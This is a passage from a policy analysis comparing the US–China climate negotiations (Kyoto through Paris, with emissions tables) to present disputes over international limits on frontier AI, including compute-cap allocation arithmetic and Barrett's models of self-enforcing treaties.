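President Bill Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, writing to senators that it "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy. China ratified the protocol in 2002. Ratifying appealed to China because the protocol let rich countries meet part of their targets by paying for cuts in poorer ones, and Chinese projects earned more than half of the resulting credits.

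The Kyoto Protocol was the closest the climate talks came to a binding limit on emissions, but its enforcement was weak. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they rose well above that level instead. Canada withdrew in 2012, before anyone could hold it to account, and faced no penalty.

### Four ways to count

The quarrel over Kyoto was partly about which emissions to count. The table draws on the Global Carbon Budget, an annual assessment by an international team of scientists. The annual figures are calculated from the 2026 edition, with the world total and Chinese share taken from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* and the American share from CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026). *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein 2026) gives the per-person and cumulative figures in tonnes of carbon, converted here to tonnes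 of carbon dioxide. The last row shows the cumulative totals divided by present populations.

| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement | United States | China | Which is higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, 2026 (projected) | 5.0 billion tonnes (13% of world) | 12.2 billion tonnes (32%) | China, 2.5 times |
| Per person, 2024 | 14.3 tonnes | 8.8 tonnes | US, 1.6 times |
| Cumulative, 1850–2024 | 440 billion tonnes (24%) | 290 billion tonnes (15%) | US, 1.5 times |
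| Cumulative per person alive today | about 1,260 tonnes | about 210 tonnes | US, 6 times |

Annual emissions support the American claim that no agreement can work without China. China passed the United States around 2006 and now emits so much that cuts elsewhere could not offset continued growth there. But national totals depend on where borders are drawn. If China were four countries, each with about the population of the United States, each would emit roughly 3 billion tonnes a year, compared with 5 billion for the United States.

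**Emissions per person** have long supported China's case. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain argued that everyone has an equal claim on the atmosphere's capacity to absorb pollution. The philosopher Henry Shue added in 1993 that emissions needed for subsistence should not count the same as those from luxuries. His argument applies more readily to a Chinese farmer's stove than to a new steelworks or a wealthy household in Shanghai. China's average is now well above the world's 4.8 tonnes and the European Union's 5.5, while India's is about 2.2, so Indian officials could use this measure against China.

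Cumulative emissions support the claim that the United States owes a debt for past damage. In 1997 Brazil proposed setting rich countries' targets in proportion to their contributions to warming. Including deforestation and other changes in land use strengthens the case against the United States. *World's biggest historic polluter* (Evans, 2026) puts the totals since 1850 at 542 billion tonnes for the United States and 336 billion for China. The United States still ranks first when methane and nitrous oxide are added. Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on greenhouse gas emissions and their climate impacts* attributes about 0.3°C of warming to the United States and about 0.2°C to China.

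Eric Posner and David Weisbach, in *Climate Change Justice* (2010), object that many of the people who caused those emissions are dead, and that for most of the period nobody knew the harm they were doing. Shue replies that Americans alive today still enjoy wealth their predecessors built by burning fossil fuels. The starting date matters a great deal. The UN's climate scientists published their first assessment in 1990, so ignorance is a poor excuse for anything emitted since, and China has emitted more than the United States since then.

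Even counting from 1850, China's total emissions may not stay below those of the US for long. The Guardian's *Historical cumulative fossil CO2 emissions since 1850* (2026) shows a gap of 150 billion tonnes between the two countries. At 2026 rates China would close it in about 21 years, though the gap per person would remain wide.

Chinese officials have also argued that the countries that buy Chinese goods should be responsible for the emissions from making them. In 2009 Li Gao, a senior climate negotiator, said that exports caused 15–25% of China's emissions. Counting emissions where goods are consumed moves some of the responsibility to richer countries, but China remains the largest annual emitter.

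Kyoto set each target as a percentage of the country's 1990 emissions rather than by any of these measures. Under this approach, known as grandfathering, countries that had polluted more received larger allowances. It suited the United States much better than equal allowances per person would have, but the Senate still considered the result unfair because China had no emissions limit.

Recent research makes the old lists harder to defend. Ritchie (2026), in *Which Countries Have Exceeded Their Carbon Budgets?*, finds that the Annex II countries, with about 16% of the world's people, account for 60–66% of emissions beyond countries' carbon budgets. That share has fallen steadily for a decade, and China and the Gulf states, which are on neither list, are among the largest overshooters. The Center for Global Development's *Not Fit for Purpose* argues that the classifications have to change.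 This is difficult because the convention requires a country's approval to move it onto either list.

### The right to check

China's exemption became much harder to sustain once it was the largest annual emitter. At Bali in 2007, China and other developing countries agreed to negotiate "measurable, reportable and verifiable" action of their own. The phrase did not specify who would verify that action, and disagreement over this nearly caused the Copenhagen summit to collapse in December 2009.

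China arrived in Copenhagen with a voluntary target to cut its carbon intensity, meaning emissions per unit of economic output, by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020. Emissions could still grow under this target as long as the economy grew faster. At 8% annual growth, the economy would more than triple over the 15 years, and China could meet its target while emitting 75–90% more. The United States offered to cut its total emissions by about 17% over the same period, but the offer depended on a climate bill that later failed in the Senate.

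American negotiators wanted outsiders to check China's progress. An intensity target needs more checking than most, because a government can meet it on paper by understating its coal use or overstating its economic growth. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said the United States would help raise $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020, but only as part of a deal in which all major economies were open about their actions. President Barack Obama told the summit that without such accountability an agreement would be "empty words on a page".

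China replied that it was paying for its own cuts and had promised them voluntarily, so other countries had no right to inspect them. He Yafei, its vice foreign minister, offered dialogue that was not intrusive and did not infringe on China's sovereignty. The convention and the Kyoto Protocol also supported Beijing's position, since they required outside review only of the industrialised countries.

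Obama settled the matter on the last day with Premier Wen Jiabao and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. Under the Copenhagen Accord, developing countries, including China, would do their own checks on the emissions cuts they funded and report the results every two years. Other countries could ask about those results through "international consultations and analysis", under guidelines to protect national sovereignty. International verification would apply only to projects that received foreign money. Several governments objected to a deal they had not helped write, so the full conference only "took note" of it. Its members adopted the main points a year later in Cancún.

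American suspicions had some basis. In 2012 Dabo Guan and colleagues reported in *Nature Climate Change* that China's provincial energy statistics for 2010 implied 1.4 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide than its national ones. In 2015 the Chinese government revised its figures for past coal use sharply upwards. Both discrepancies could be found without foreign inspectors, because researchers could compare published figures. China submitted its first two-yearly report, due at the end of 2014, in January 2017.

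Besides the dispute over checking, China had negotiators remove a long-term goal under which the world would halve its emissions by 2050 and rich countries would cut theirs by 80%. European leaders were baffled that China would object to a target for other countries. But the two targets together implied a limit for developing countries too. If rich and developing countries each emitted 50 of every 100 tonnes at the start, halving the total would leave 50 tonnes, of which rich countries would emit 10 and developing countries 40. Developing countries would therefore have to cut their emissions by a fifth while their populations and economies grew. China saw this as a ceiling on its growth that it had never agreed to.

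### From Beijing to Paris

In 2014 the two governments stopped trying to settle what each was obliged to do. On 12 November, after months of secret talks, Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced their plans in Beijing. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025. China would stop its carbon dioxide emissions from rising by around 2030, try to do so earlier, and raise the share of its energy from non-fossil sources to about 20%. They kept the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" but added "in light of different national circumstances", which allowed a country's duties to change as it grew richer.

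Both leaders had domestic reasons for their pledges. Thick smog over Beijing in January 2013 had angered the public, and in March 2014 Premier Li Keqiang declared war on pollution. Burning less coal would reduce both air pollution and carbon dioxide emissions. China also wanted to rely less on imported fuel, and it had become the largest maker of solar panels. In the United States, cheap shale gas was already replacing coal in power stations. Obama had begun to regulate those power stations under an existing law because Congress would not pass a new one. A Chinese pledge let him answer the objection that American cuts were pointless.

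Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, said the deal required the Chinese to do "nothing at all for 16 years". That was unfair, since the White House estimated that China would have to build 800–1,000 gigawatts of clean generating capacity by 2030, close to the total capacity of the American electricity system. But the pledge did not limit how high China's emissions could peak, so China could keep to it and still emit much more in the meantime.

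The Paris Agreement of December 2015 extended the same approach to almost every country. Governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Each country is legally required to set its own target, called a nationally determined contribution, and to submit a new one every five years, but it is not legally required to meet the target. On the last day of the talks, American lawyers noticed that the final text said developed countries "shall" make economy-wide cuts. They insisted on "should", because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's consent, and the secretariat corrected the word as a drafting error. Obama could then join by executive action. He and Xi submitted their countries' documents together in September 2016.

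The Paris Agreement also resolved most of the Copenhagen quarrel. Every country reports its emissions and progress under one system, and outside experts review the reports. Developing countries that need it have some flexibility. The reviews must be "non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respect sovereignty, which is close to what China wanted in 2009, but they apply to China and the United States alike. The legal scholar Lavanya Rajamani points out that the agreement kept the distinction between rich and poor countries, though its strength varies by subject. Each country in effect decides its own share when it sets its target, but only developed countries are obliged to provide money.

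The agreement dealt with historical debt the way the United States wanted. Governments recognised that some countries suffer loss and damage from climate change, but an accompanying decision states that this gives no basis for liability or compensation.

### Departures and returns

Obama had joined the Paris Agreement without the Senate's approval, so his successor was free to leave it. On 1 June 2017 Donald Trump announced that the United States would withdraw, complaining that China could "do whatever they want for 13 years". This repeated the argument behind the Byrd–Hagel resolution, although under Paris the United States, like China, chose its own target. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the election, and Joe Biden brought the country back in February 2021. Biden promised to halve emissions from 2005 levels by 2030, and in December 2024 he set a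 target of a 61–66% cut by 2035. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026.

Evans reported on 8 January 2026 that the United States had announced plans to leave the climate convention itself, which no earlier president had tried to do. A withdrawal takes effect at least a year after formal notice, so the United States was still a member in early December 2026. The UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026), a report by the convention's secretariat, lists 43 members that must submit annual emissions figures. By August only the United States had not submitted its figures, though in 2009 it had nearly abandoned a deal because China would not be open enough.

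Leaving the convention would be harder to reverse than leaving the Paris Agreement, because only members of the convention can join the agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the convention based on the Senate's 1992 vote or would need a new one.

China never left the Paris Agreement, but it too has used climate talks as leverage. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The talks later resumed, and in November 2023 the two governments agreed that their 2035 targets would cover all greenhouse gases.

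Xi told a UN meeting by video in September 2025 that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035 and try to do better. He had already promised in 2020 that China would become carbon neutral before 2060, but this was the country's first near-term target for cutting total emissions. China again did not define the level of the peak. If the target applied to carbon dioxide alone and the peak were the 2025 level of 12.3 billion tonnes, China would still emit 11.1–11.4 billion tonnes, more than twice what the United States emits now. Some analysts had said a cut of about 30% was necessary. China's record on its earlier promises is mixed. According to Live Science's *China's carbon emissions may have reached a critical turning point*, the country's carbon intensity fell by 12% between 2020 and 2025, short of an 18% target.

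The argument over China's status continues in Congress and in climate finance negotiations. In March 2023 the House voted 415–0 for the PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act, which would have told the State Department to oppose treating China as a developing country in international agreements. Twenty-six years after the Byrd–Hagel resolution, no House member of either party was willing to vote to defend China's exemption. The Senate never passed the bill, and even if it had become law, it could not have moved China onto the convention's lists of developed countries without Beijing's approval.

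China still calls itself a developing country, partly because developing countries have no duty to pay. At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, governments set a goal of $300 billion a year for poorer countries by 2035, with rich countries taking the lead and others free to contribute voluntarily. China said it had already provided 177 billion yuan (about $24.5 billion) since 2016. It is willing to pay for climate projects in other developing countries, but as a favour and in amounts it chooses. The United States is similarly willing to lead but does not admit that it owes a debt.

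### What happened to emissions

Emissions figures make the Kyoto Protocol look more effective than it was. Annex I emissions fell by 31% between 1990 and 2024, according to the UNFCCC, but that total excludes the United States, which submitted no data. About two thirds of the fall took place in former communist countries, whose emissions had already dropped 42% by 2000 as their old industries collapsed. In the other Annex I countries, emissions in 2010, midway through Kyoto's first period, were almost the same as in 1990.

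Those countries might have emitted more without the protocol. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), compared countries with and without targets and estimated that accepting one reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%. Emissions from what its people consumed did not fall, because they imported more goods from countries without targets. China was the largest of these, so exempting it made the limits on others less effective. That was part of the Senate's complaint, though the United States had no binding target either.

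Neither country fully kept to the spirit of the 2014 announcement. American emissions in 2025 were about a fifth below their 2005 level, short of the 26–28% cut that Obama promised. The fall came more from cheap gas and renewable power than from any international commitment. China reached its 20% share of non-fossil energy about five years early, but its emissions grew by 2.5% a year in the decade to 2024, as Friedlingstein reports. They may now be at or near their peak. The Global Carbon Project expects them to fall by 0.9% in 2026, and finds that China accounts for half of the emissions the world avoids through renewable energy and electric vehicles.

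Growth in total carbon dioxide emissions slowed to 0.3% a year over the past decade, from 1.7% in the decade before, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). The Paris Agreement probably helped by giving governments and investors a common direction, but cheaper solar panels and batteries would have spread to some extent without it, and part of the slowdown came from less deforestation. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was still about 10% higher in 2025 than in 2015, the year of the agreement, according to CICERO's *New figures confirm* (2025). Scientists expect a small fall in 2026, largely because of an oil shock caused by the conflict with Iran.

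The UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that the world was heading for about 2.8°C of warming under existing policies, and for 2.3–2.5°C if every country kept its latest promises. Forecasts before the Paris Agreement were generally higher. But at 2026 emission rates, the world will use up in less than four years the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C.

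## Which arguments from the emissions dispute recur in AI?

Chinese and American officials make many of the same arguments about AI that they made about emissions. Two of these help explain what the governments do. China fears that a limit would make its disadvantage permanent, and each side refuses to accept a limit that does not apply to the other. China's claims about development and technology sharing explain its diplomacy in poorer countries better than they explain its position on frontier models.

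### Who compares AI with climate change?

Most explicit comparisons with the emissions dispute come from analysts. The Chinese foreign ministry's text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) mentions climate change only as a problem that AI could help with. It never refers to "common but differentiated responsibilities", and its nearest equivalent is a call to respect countries' "developmental differences".

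Chinese officials reuse some of the vocabulary and alliances of the climate talks. In July 2026, President Xi warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI" in his *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), though he did not say what the old injustice was. China also still works with the Group of 77, the coalition of developing countries that it sides with in climate negotiations. The G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) welcomed a new UN forum on AI governance.

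The policy analyst Jared Perlo makes the fullest comparison in *After Paris* (2025). Governments agreed in 1995 to negotiate binding emissions targets, several years before the scientific consensus on climate change became overwhelming, so Perlo thinks disagreement among experts about how dangerous AI is gives governments no reason to wait. It then took 21 annual conferences to produce the Paris Agreement, whose targets are not binding. Because AI develops much faster, Perlo wants governments to draft an agreement now so that it is ready when the dangers become concrete.

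The climate record also shows that drafting early carries a risk. The lists of industrialised countries written in 1992 suited the facts of that year, and governments have made only minor changes to them since. An AI text that sorted countries by their compute or models in 2026 could be outdated within months. Perlo acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the climate dispute involved less national security rivalry and nothing like the present concentration of compute.

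Two other analyses look at developing countries. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) note that many of these countries saw the move away from fossil fuels as a threat to growth, and ask what would happen if they came to see highly capable AI as crucial for their development. In *Common but Different Futures*, Ray (2022) proposes reviving differentiated responsibilities for AI, but only for data-centre emissions.

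### A latecomer's right to develop

Chinese officials had begun to make the argument that Abungu and colleagues anticipated. In October 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, under which all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". In 2024 China sponsored its UN resolution on AI capacity because of the widening gap between "the developed North and developing South", according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. In May 2025 China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, promised to protect developing countries' right to use AI "on an equal footing" (Zhang, *China stresses commitment to promoting AI governance*, 2025).

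This argument fits China's position less well than it did in the climate talks, which began when most Chinese people were poor. In AI, China is second in the world and far ahead of the countries it speaks for. Ray, writing for an Indian think tank, says the "incumbents of the digital revolution" are based in the United States, Europe and China. Indian or Kenyan officials could therefore use the language of an "AI divide" against Beijing.

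China mostly presents itself as a donor. In the July speech, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, AI centres run with six regional and international groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, had been set up. The training offer averages fewer than eight places per country per year across about 130 developing countries. The offer may still win goodwill, particularly while Washington stays away. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expects American hostility to global AI governance to increase Chinese influence in international organisations, though those organisations may matter less.

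The right to develop explains China's behaviour at the United Nations, where it needs votes and partners. *Framing AI at the UN* (2026), a Polish study of Chinese rhetoric there, found that China's statements on AI are largely detached from its rivalry with the United States. The right to develop is a weaker guide to what Beijing would accept in a bilateral deal on the most capable models, since few developing countries could build them.

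The American counterpart is economic competitiveness. The Byrd–Hagel resolution of 1997 opposed any climate treaty that would seriously harm the US economy. Trump's first AI order of 2025 listed "economic competitiveness" among the purposes of American dominance in AI, and his December order on state laws said that companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". In 2024 a bipartisan group of four senators published an AI roadmap that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research, partly to keep the United States ahead.

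The economic argument has influenced American policy on both emissions and AI. In each dispute, officials could cite a real rival and still exaggerate the economic cost of a limit.

### The charge that the leader wants to freeze its advantage

At Copenhagen, China removed a global target because it implied a ceiling on Chinese growth. Its objections to American ideas about AI safety are similar. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state media, accused the United States on 30 August of trying to turn its own "safety boundaries" into default global rules. The account also demanded that all participants jointly draw a clear line between genuine security threats and "mere technological competition". Xi had made the point in milder terms in July, when he opposed "overstretching the national security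 concept" in AI.

Both statements predate Amodei's essay, so the suspicion did not begin with it. The suspicion also has a basis in arithmetic, because the effect of a limit depends heavily on how negotiators divide it.

### Dividing 100 units of compute

Suppose the two countries agree to cap their combined compute at its present level, and call that level 100 units. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Leaving out third countries, the United States has 88 units and China has 12. The table compares three ways of dividing the cap. The last is based on population, for which the ratio of the United States to China is about 20 to 80.

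| Rule | US allowance | Chinese allowance | What the US must do | What China may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present share | 88 | 12 | Stop growing | Stop growing |
| Equal between states | 50 | 50 | Give up 38 units (43% of its total) | Grow to about 4 times its present total |
| By population | 20 | 80 | Give up 68 units (77% of its total) | Grow to nearly 7 times its present total |

The first rule is grandfathering, which Kyoto applied to emissions. It would burden the United States least and hold China at about a seventh of American compute. If both countries then cut their compute by 10%, as under a Kyoto-style target, that ratio would stay the same.

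Grandfathering, which favours the United States in AI, would favour China in emissions. It would give China 71 of every 100 units and the United States 29, based on the two countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 2026. China could therefore defend present shares in climate negotiations and oppose them in AI negotiations, and the United States could do the reverse.

Comparing compute per person would extend the argument for equal emissions per person to AI. By this measure, China has a stronger case in AI than it ever had on emissions, since the United States has about 29 times as much compute per person as China. Chinese officials nevertheless tend to speak of equal rights for countries. Equal rights for each person would help India as much as China, and would be hard to reconcile with the wide differences in access to AI within China.

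The second and third rules look unrealistic because no American president could agree to scrap nearly half of the country's AI chips. The United States could keep all 88 of its units if the cap were raised to 176 with equal shares, or to 440 with shares based on population. But if the two countries' compute grew at the worldwide rate of 3.3-fold a year, their total would take about 6 months to reach 176 and about 15 to reach 440, and until then the cap would do little to slow either country.

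A larger allowance would also be of little use to China unless it had enough chips to fill it. Huawei makes too few, so China would need to import chips that Washington now withholds. Alternatively, China could lease its unused allowance to American companies, much as the Kyoto Protocol let rich countries pay for emissions cuts elsewhere. American companies would then keep their chips and pay China instead of cutting back, which Congress would be unlikely to approve.

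The starting figures depend on what analysts count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that, excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned 71%. A division based on ownership would therefore start at about 93 to 7 in America's favor, and grandfathering would be even worse for China.

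Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad raises a question from the climate talks about which country's total it should count toward. In those talks, Chinese officials wanted emissions from exported goods counted in the country that bought them. Negotiators could count a rented chip in Malaysia toward Malaysia's total, that of the owner's country or that of the user's country. Each government's preference would depend on how the cap was divided. Under grandfathering, a larger starting total would earn a larger allowance, so China would gain from declaring every chip it could, including rented and smuggled ones. It would gain from declaring as few as possible if its allowance were fixed.

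### Why a freeze on capability is different

A freeze on capability would limit how good models may become, but not the number of chips. If the ceiling were today's best American model, American companies would have to stop at once, while Chinese companies could continue until they caught up, which takes 12 months in Gan's example. American opponents could repeat McConnell's objection to the 2014 climate announcement, that it required China to do nothing for years.

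| Rule | Who stops, and when | Gap between the best models | Chips available to run them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute frozen at present shares | Both stop adding chips at once | The United States probably stays ahead, as algorithms keep improving | 88 to 12 |
| One ceiling, at the best American model | The United States at once, China when it catches up | Closes | 88 to 12 at the start, with no limit on growth |
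| Separate ceilings, at each country's best model | Both at once | Stays at about six to nine months | 88 to 12 at the start, with no limit on growth |

The single ceiling would take away American companies' main commercial advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for their models partly because those models are better than the free Chinese ones, which would no longer be true once Chinese models reached the ceiling. But the United States would still have about seven times as many chips as China for running equally good models, and could keep adding more. A compute cap would do more to restrict China's plans to spread AI through its economy.

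The Chinese fear of being frozen in second place is therefore reasonable for limits that grandfather existing compute or set separate ceilings, but mistaken for a single ceiling, which would let China catch up in models. Beijing has so far accepted a hotline and a statement on nuclear weapons, neither of which affects its position in the race. That record is consistent with the fear but only suggestive, because Washington gave up nothing by agreeing to those steps either.

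### Refusing to be bound alone

In 1997 the US Senate refused to accept emissions limits that exempted China. Perlo blames this failure on negotiators who were too optimistic about what American politicians would ratify, and thinks both countries should learn from it. The mistake looks worse because the Senate had made its position known about five months before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol. By the same reasoning, an AI agreement that required more of the United States than of China would need support in Congress before the governments settled its terms.

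As in the emissions dispute, both sides in AI now refuse to act alone. Yuyuan Tantian's August post said the United States must prove that its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks. In a private version of the argument, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu saw no point in holding back while other companies carried on. Anthropic's idea of a pause also depends on reciprocity. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop together, under verification, so both the United States and China would need to take part.

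A government has a sound reason to refuse a limit that does not bind its rival, as models of racing show. But it may still refuse if the rival accepts limits too. China accepted its first emissions commitments in the years after Kyoto, and under the Paris Agreement both countries set their own targets. Trump still withdrew the United States from the agreement twice, complaining the first time that China could do what it liked. When he rejected a slowdown in AI in September 2026, he did not offer to reconsider if China slowed down too, and in November he opposed global regulation of AI altogether.

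China's condition was not firm either. Its officials met Bessent and Greer in New York three weeks after the August post, before the American companies had signed even their voluntary standards. Beijing may not have considered those talks "substantive", but its demand looks more like an opening position. Reciprocity is probably necessary for a binding limit, but neither government has shown that it would be sufficient.

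### Sharing technology

The 1992 climate convention made what developing countries would do depend on the money and technology they received. China's 2025 AI plan calls for governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and encourages leading AI countries to help others with infrastructure, joint laboratories and data. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a newer plan that includes better access to computing power and more open-source development. At the Security Council in 2024, Fu opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", as Zhang reported in *UN envoy urges equitable AI tech access to bridge North-South divide* (2024).

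For itself, China mainly wants permission to buy AI technology. Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials feared the United States could use Anthropic's Mythos as a weapon against them, and that they asked why the company denied China access to it for normal purposes. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told senators that the company refuses to serve firms majority-owned by Chinese companies, even if those firms are outside China. He called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States.

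The US government has treated wider access as a danger in itself. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill containing the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, but Congress dropped the provision from the final law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further and ordered Anthropic to stop giving anyone outside the United States access to its frontier models, according to Fortune (2026). The order gave some support to the Chinese complaint about barriers, since it applied to friendly and developing countries as well as to China.

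Chinese developers do share technology by publishing their models' weights, and Fortune reports that these models are popular in many developing countries because they perform well for their price. Publishing weights is a more useful contribution than offering a few thousand training places. It also brings Chinese companies users and influence, so they may not be doing it out of generosity.

Beijing's import policy is harder to reconcile with its demand for access. In 2026 China restricted imports of American H200 chips that Washington had agreed to sell. If its only grievance were a shortage of technology, Chinese officials would presumably have let more of them in. They seem to object at least as much to American control over the supply, which Washington could tighten again at any time. A one-off sale would not remove that objection, and a promise of steady supply might remove only part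 of it.

### Outside inspection

In 2009 China argued that its emissions cuts were voluntary, so foreigners had no right to check them. This argument has no direct equivalent in AI, because neither government seems to have publicly proposed inspecting the other's laboratories. China's 2025 AI plan lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles and suggests "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which governments could accept tests done elsewhere. Such an arrangement resembles the Copenhagen compromise, under which China checked its own cuts.

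The two countries' positions on verification have also changed. At Copenhagen, the United States wanted outsiders to verify what China did. Now a Chinese account calls for proof of audits at American companies, while the Trump administration objects to any international authority over American AI. Each government wants more information about the other's models than it is willing to share about its own.

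The appeal to sovereignty recurs in AI, but it explains little by itself. China eventually accepted expert reviews under the Paris Agreement once they applied to every country and remained non-intrusive. Similar terms might work for chip counts or shared tests, but would be much less likely to work for model weights, which a government could refuse to reveal even if it thought the rules were fair.

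### Promises and elections

Chinese negotiators have good reason to doubt that an American promise would outlast the president who made it, though few people in China say so publicly about AI. The clearest statement found is a comment on the newsletter Geopolitechs, in which an anonymous reader warned China against agreements that Americans could not guarantee "against a shift in political leadership". The comment does not show what official policy is. In *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*, Sun, a scholar at Tsinghua University, describes a prevailing view that the current American administration treats global governance as unilateral or transactional, but does not discuss elections.

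The events themselves are better evidence. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and the Geneva talks lapsed when the administration changed. China was also a party to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Obama made without the Senate's consent and Trump abandoned in 2018. Beijing now complains of broken understandings even when there has been no election in between, as it did over the November 2026 chip rule.

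This doubt gives China a reason to prefer commitments that Washington cannot easily take back. A new president could cancel a licence to buy more chips, for example, but chips already delivered would still work. For the same reason, Beijing would be unwise to make a permanent concession, such as disclosing the details of its chip production, in return for an executive promise. Americans have a similar doubt about China, which has more stable leadership but has suspended both climate and nuclear talks over disputes about Taiwan.

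## Where does the comparison with emissions fail?

A state that ignores a climate agreement still benefits from other countries' cuts, while a state that ignores an AI agreement may gain power over the countries that keep it. An AI limit is harder to sustain for that reason, and also because the technology advances quickly and is difficult to measure. But far fewer states would have to agree, and a state that lost control of its own AI would probably be among the victims.

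*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likens AI to nuclear and biological weapons in its possible death toll, and to pollution in the economic benefits lost by restricting it.

| | Greenhouse gases | Frontier AI | Effect on an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state outside the deal | Enjoys others' cuts | May gain power over others | Harder |
| Source of the danger | Gas that has built up over time | Mainly the most capable systems | Harder to tolerate cheating, but no debt for the past |
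| Control of supply | Many countries have coal | A few companies make the chips | Easier, if members get access |
| Measurement | Fuel data show emissions | Compute only partly shows capability | Harder |
| States needed at first | Dozens | Two | Easier |
| Pace | Decades | Months | Mostly harder |
| Substitutes | Solar, wind, batteries | Partial at best | Harder |
| Who suffers from a state's own excess | Mostly other countries | That state as well | Easier |

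### Free-riding and strategic advantage

A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs an American company $40 and prevents $100 of damage worldwide, $15 of it in the United States. The world gains $60 overall, but the United States loses $25 if it acts alone. It would rather let other countries cut their emissions, which economists call free-riding.

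The economist Scott Barrett gives an early example in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to make that cut at home, and none did. By 2004 global emissions had risen 32%.

If China refuses to cut, an American cut still prevents $15 of damage at home. China's refusal therefore barely changes the United States' reason to cut, which was weak to begin with. In AI, as in the earlier trust game, a rival's refusal makes restraint much worse for the country that holds back. Governments in climate talks mostly fear paying for others' benefit, but in AI they also fear domination, so a smaller doubt about the other side can be enough to prevent a deal.

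The same rivalry makes retaliation more likely. A country that free-rides on climate harms nearly 200 countries a little, and each would prefer that another imposed the sanctions. A breach of an AI agreement would mainly threaten one rival, and that rival would have good reason to respond. Barrett notes that trade agreements are easier to enforce for the same reason. When the United States imposed illegal tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

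### Barrett's self-enforcing treaties

No world government exists to make states keep their promises, so Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) examines which treaties would survive anyway. A treaty is self-enforcing if each member does better by staying in and complying than by leaving, given how the others would respond.

In a simple model with 100 identical countries, a country that cuts its emissions loses 5 points but gives every country, including itself, 2 points. No country would cut alone, because it would lose a net 3 points. If all 100 cut, each would gain a net 195 points.

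But a treaty with 100 members would not last. A country that left would save 5 points and lose only 2, because the other 99 would still benefit from continuing their cuts. Countries would keep leaving until three remained, each gaining 1 point (3 × 2 − 5). If one of those three left, the other two would each give up 5 points to get 4, so they would stop cutting too, and the country that left would lose its 1-point gain. The three-member treaty is therefore self-enforcing, but it delivers only 3% of the possible cuts.

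If each country lost 150 points by cutting its emissions, rather than 5, a treaty could hold with 75 members. But each country would then gain only 50 points even if every country cut. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, similarly proves that treaties can sustain worldwide cooperation only when the gains from it are small. The number of countries that can cooperate fully depends on the problem, and for some problems it is fewer than three.

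A treaty between two countries can do much better. Suppose a country that restrains itself loses 5 points, but its restraint gives each country 3. Each then loses 2 points by acting alone and gains 1 when both act. If either leaves the treaty, the other stops too and the gain disappears. The treaty is therefore self-enforcing and achieves the full gain from cooperation, provided that each country can detect the other's departure and respond before the other benefits from leaving.

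Barrett's 2008 article sets three tests for a climate treaty, which must attract members, make them comply and require substantial cuts, all at the same time. Kyoto failed all three, and its main penalty was easy to escape. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a limit for that period high enough to cancel the penalty.

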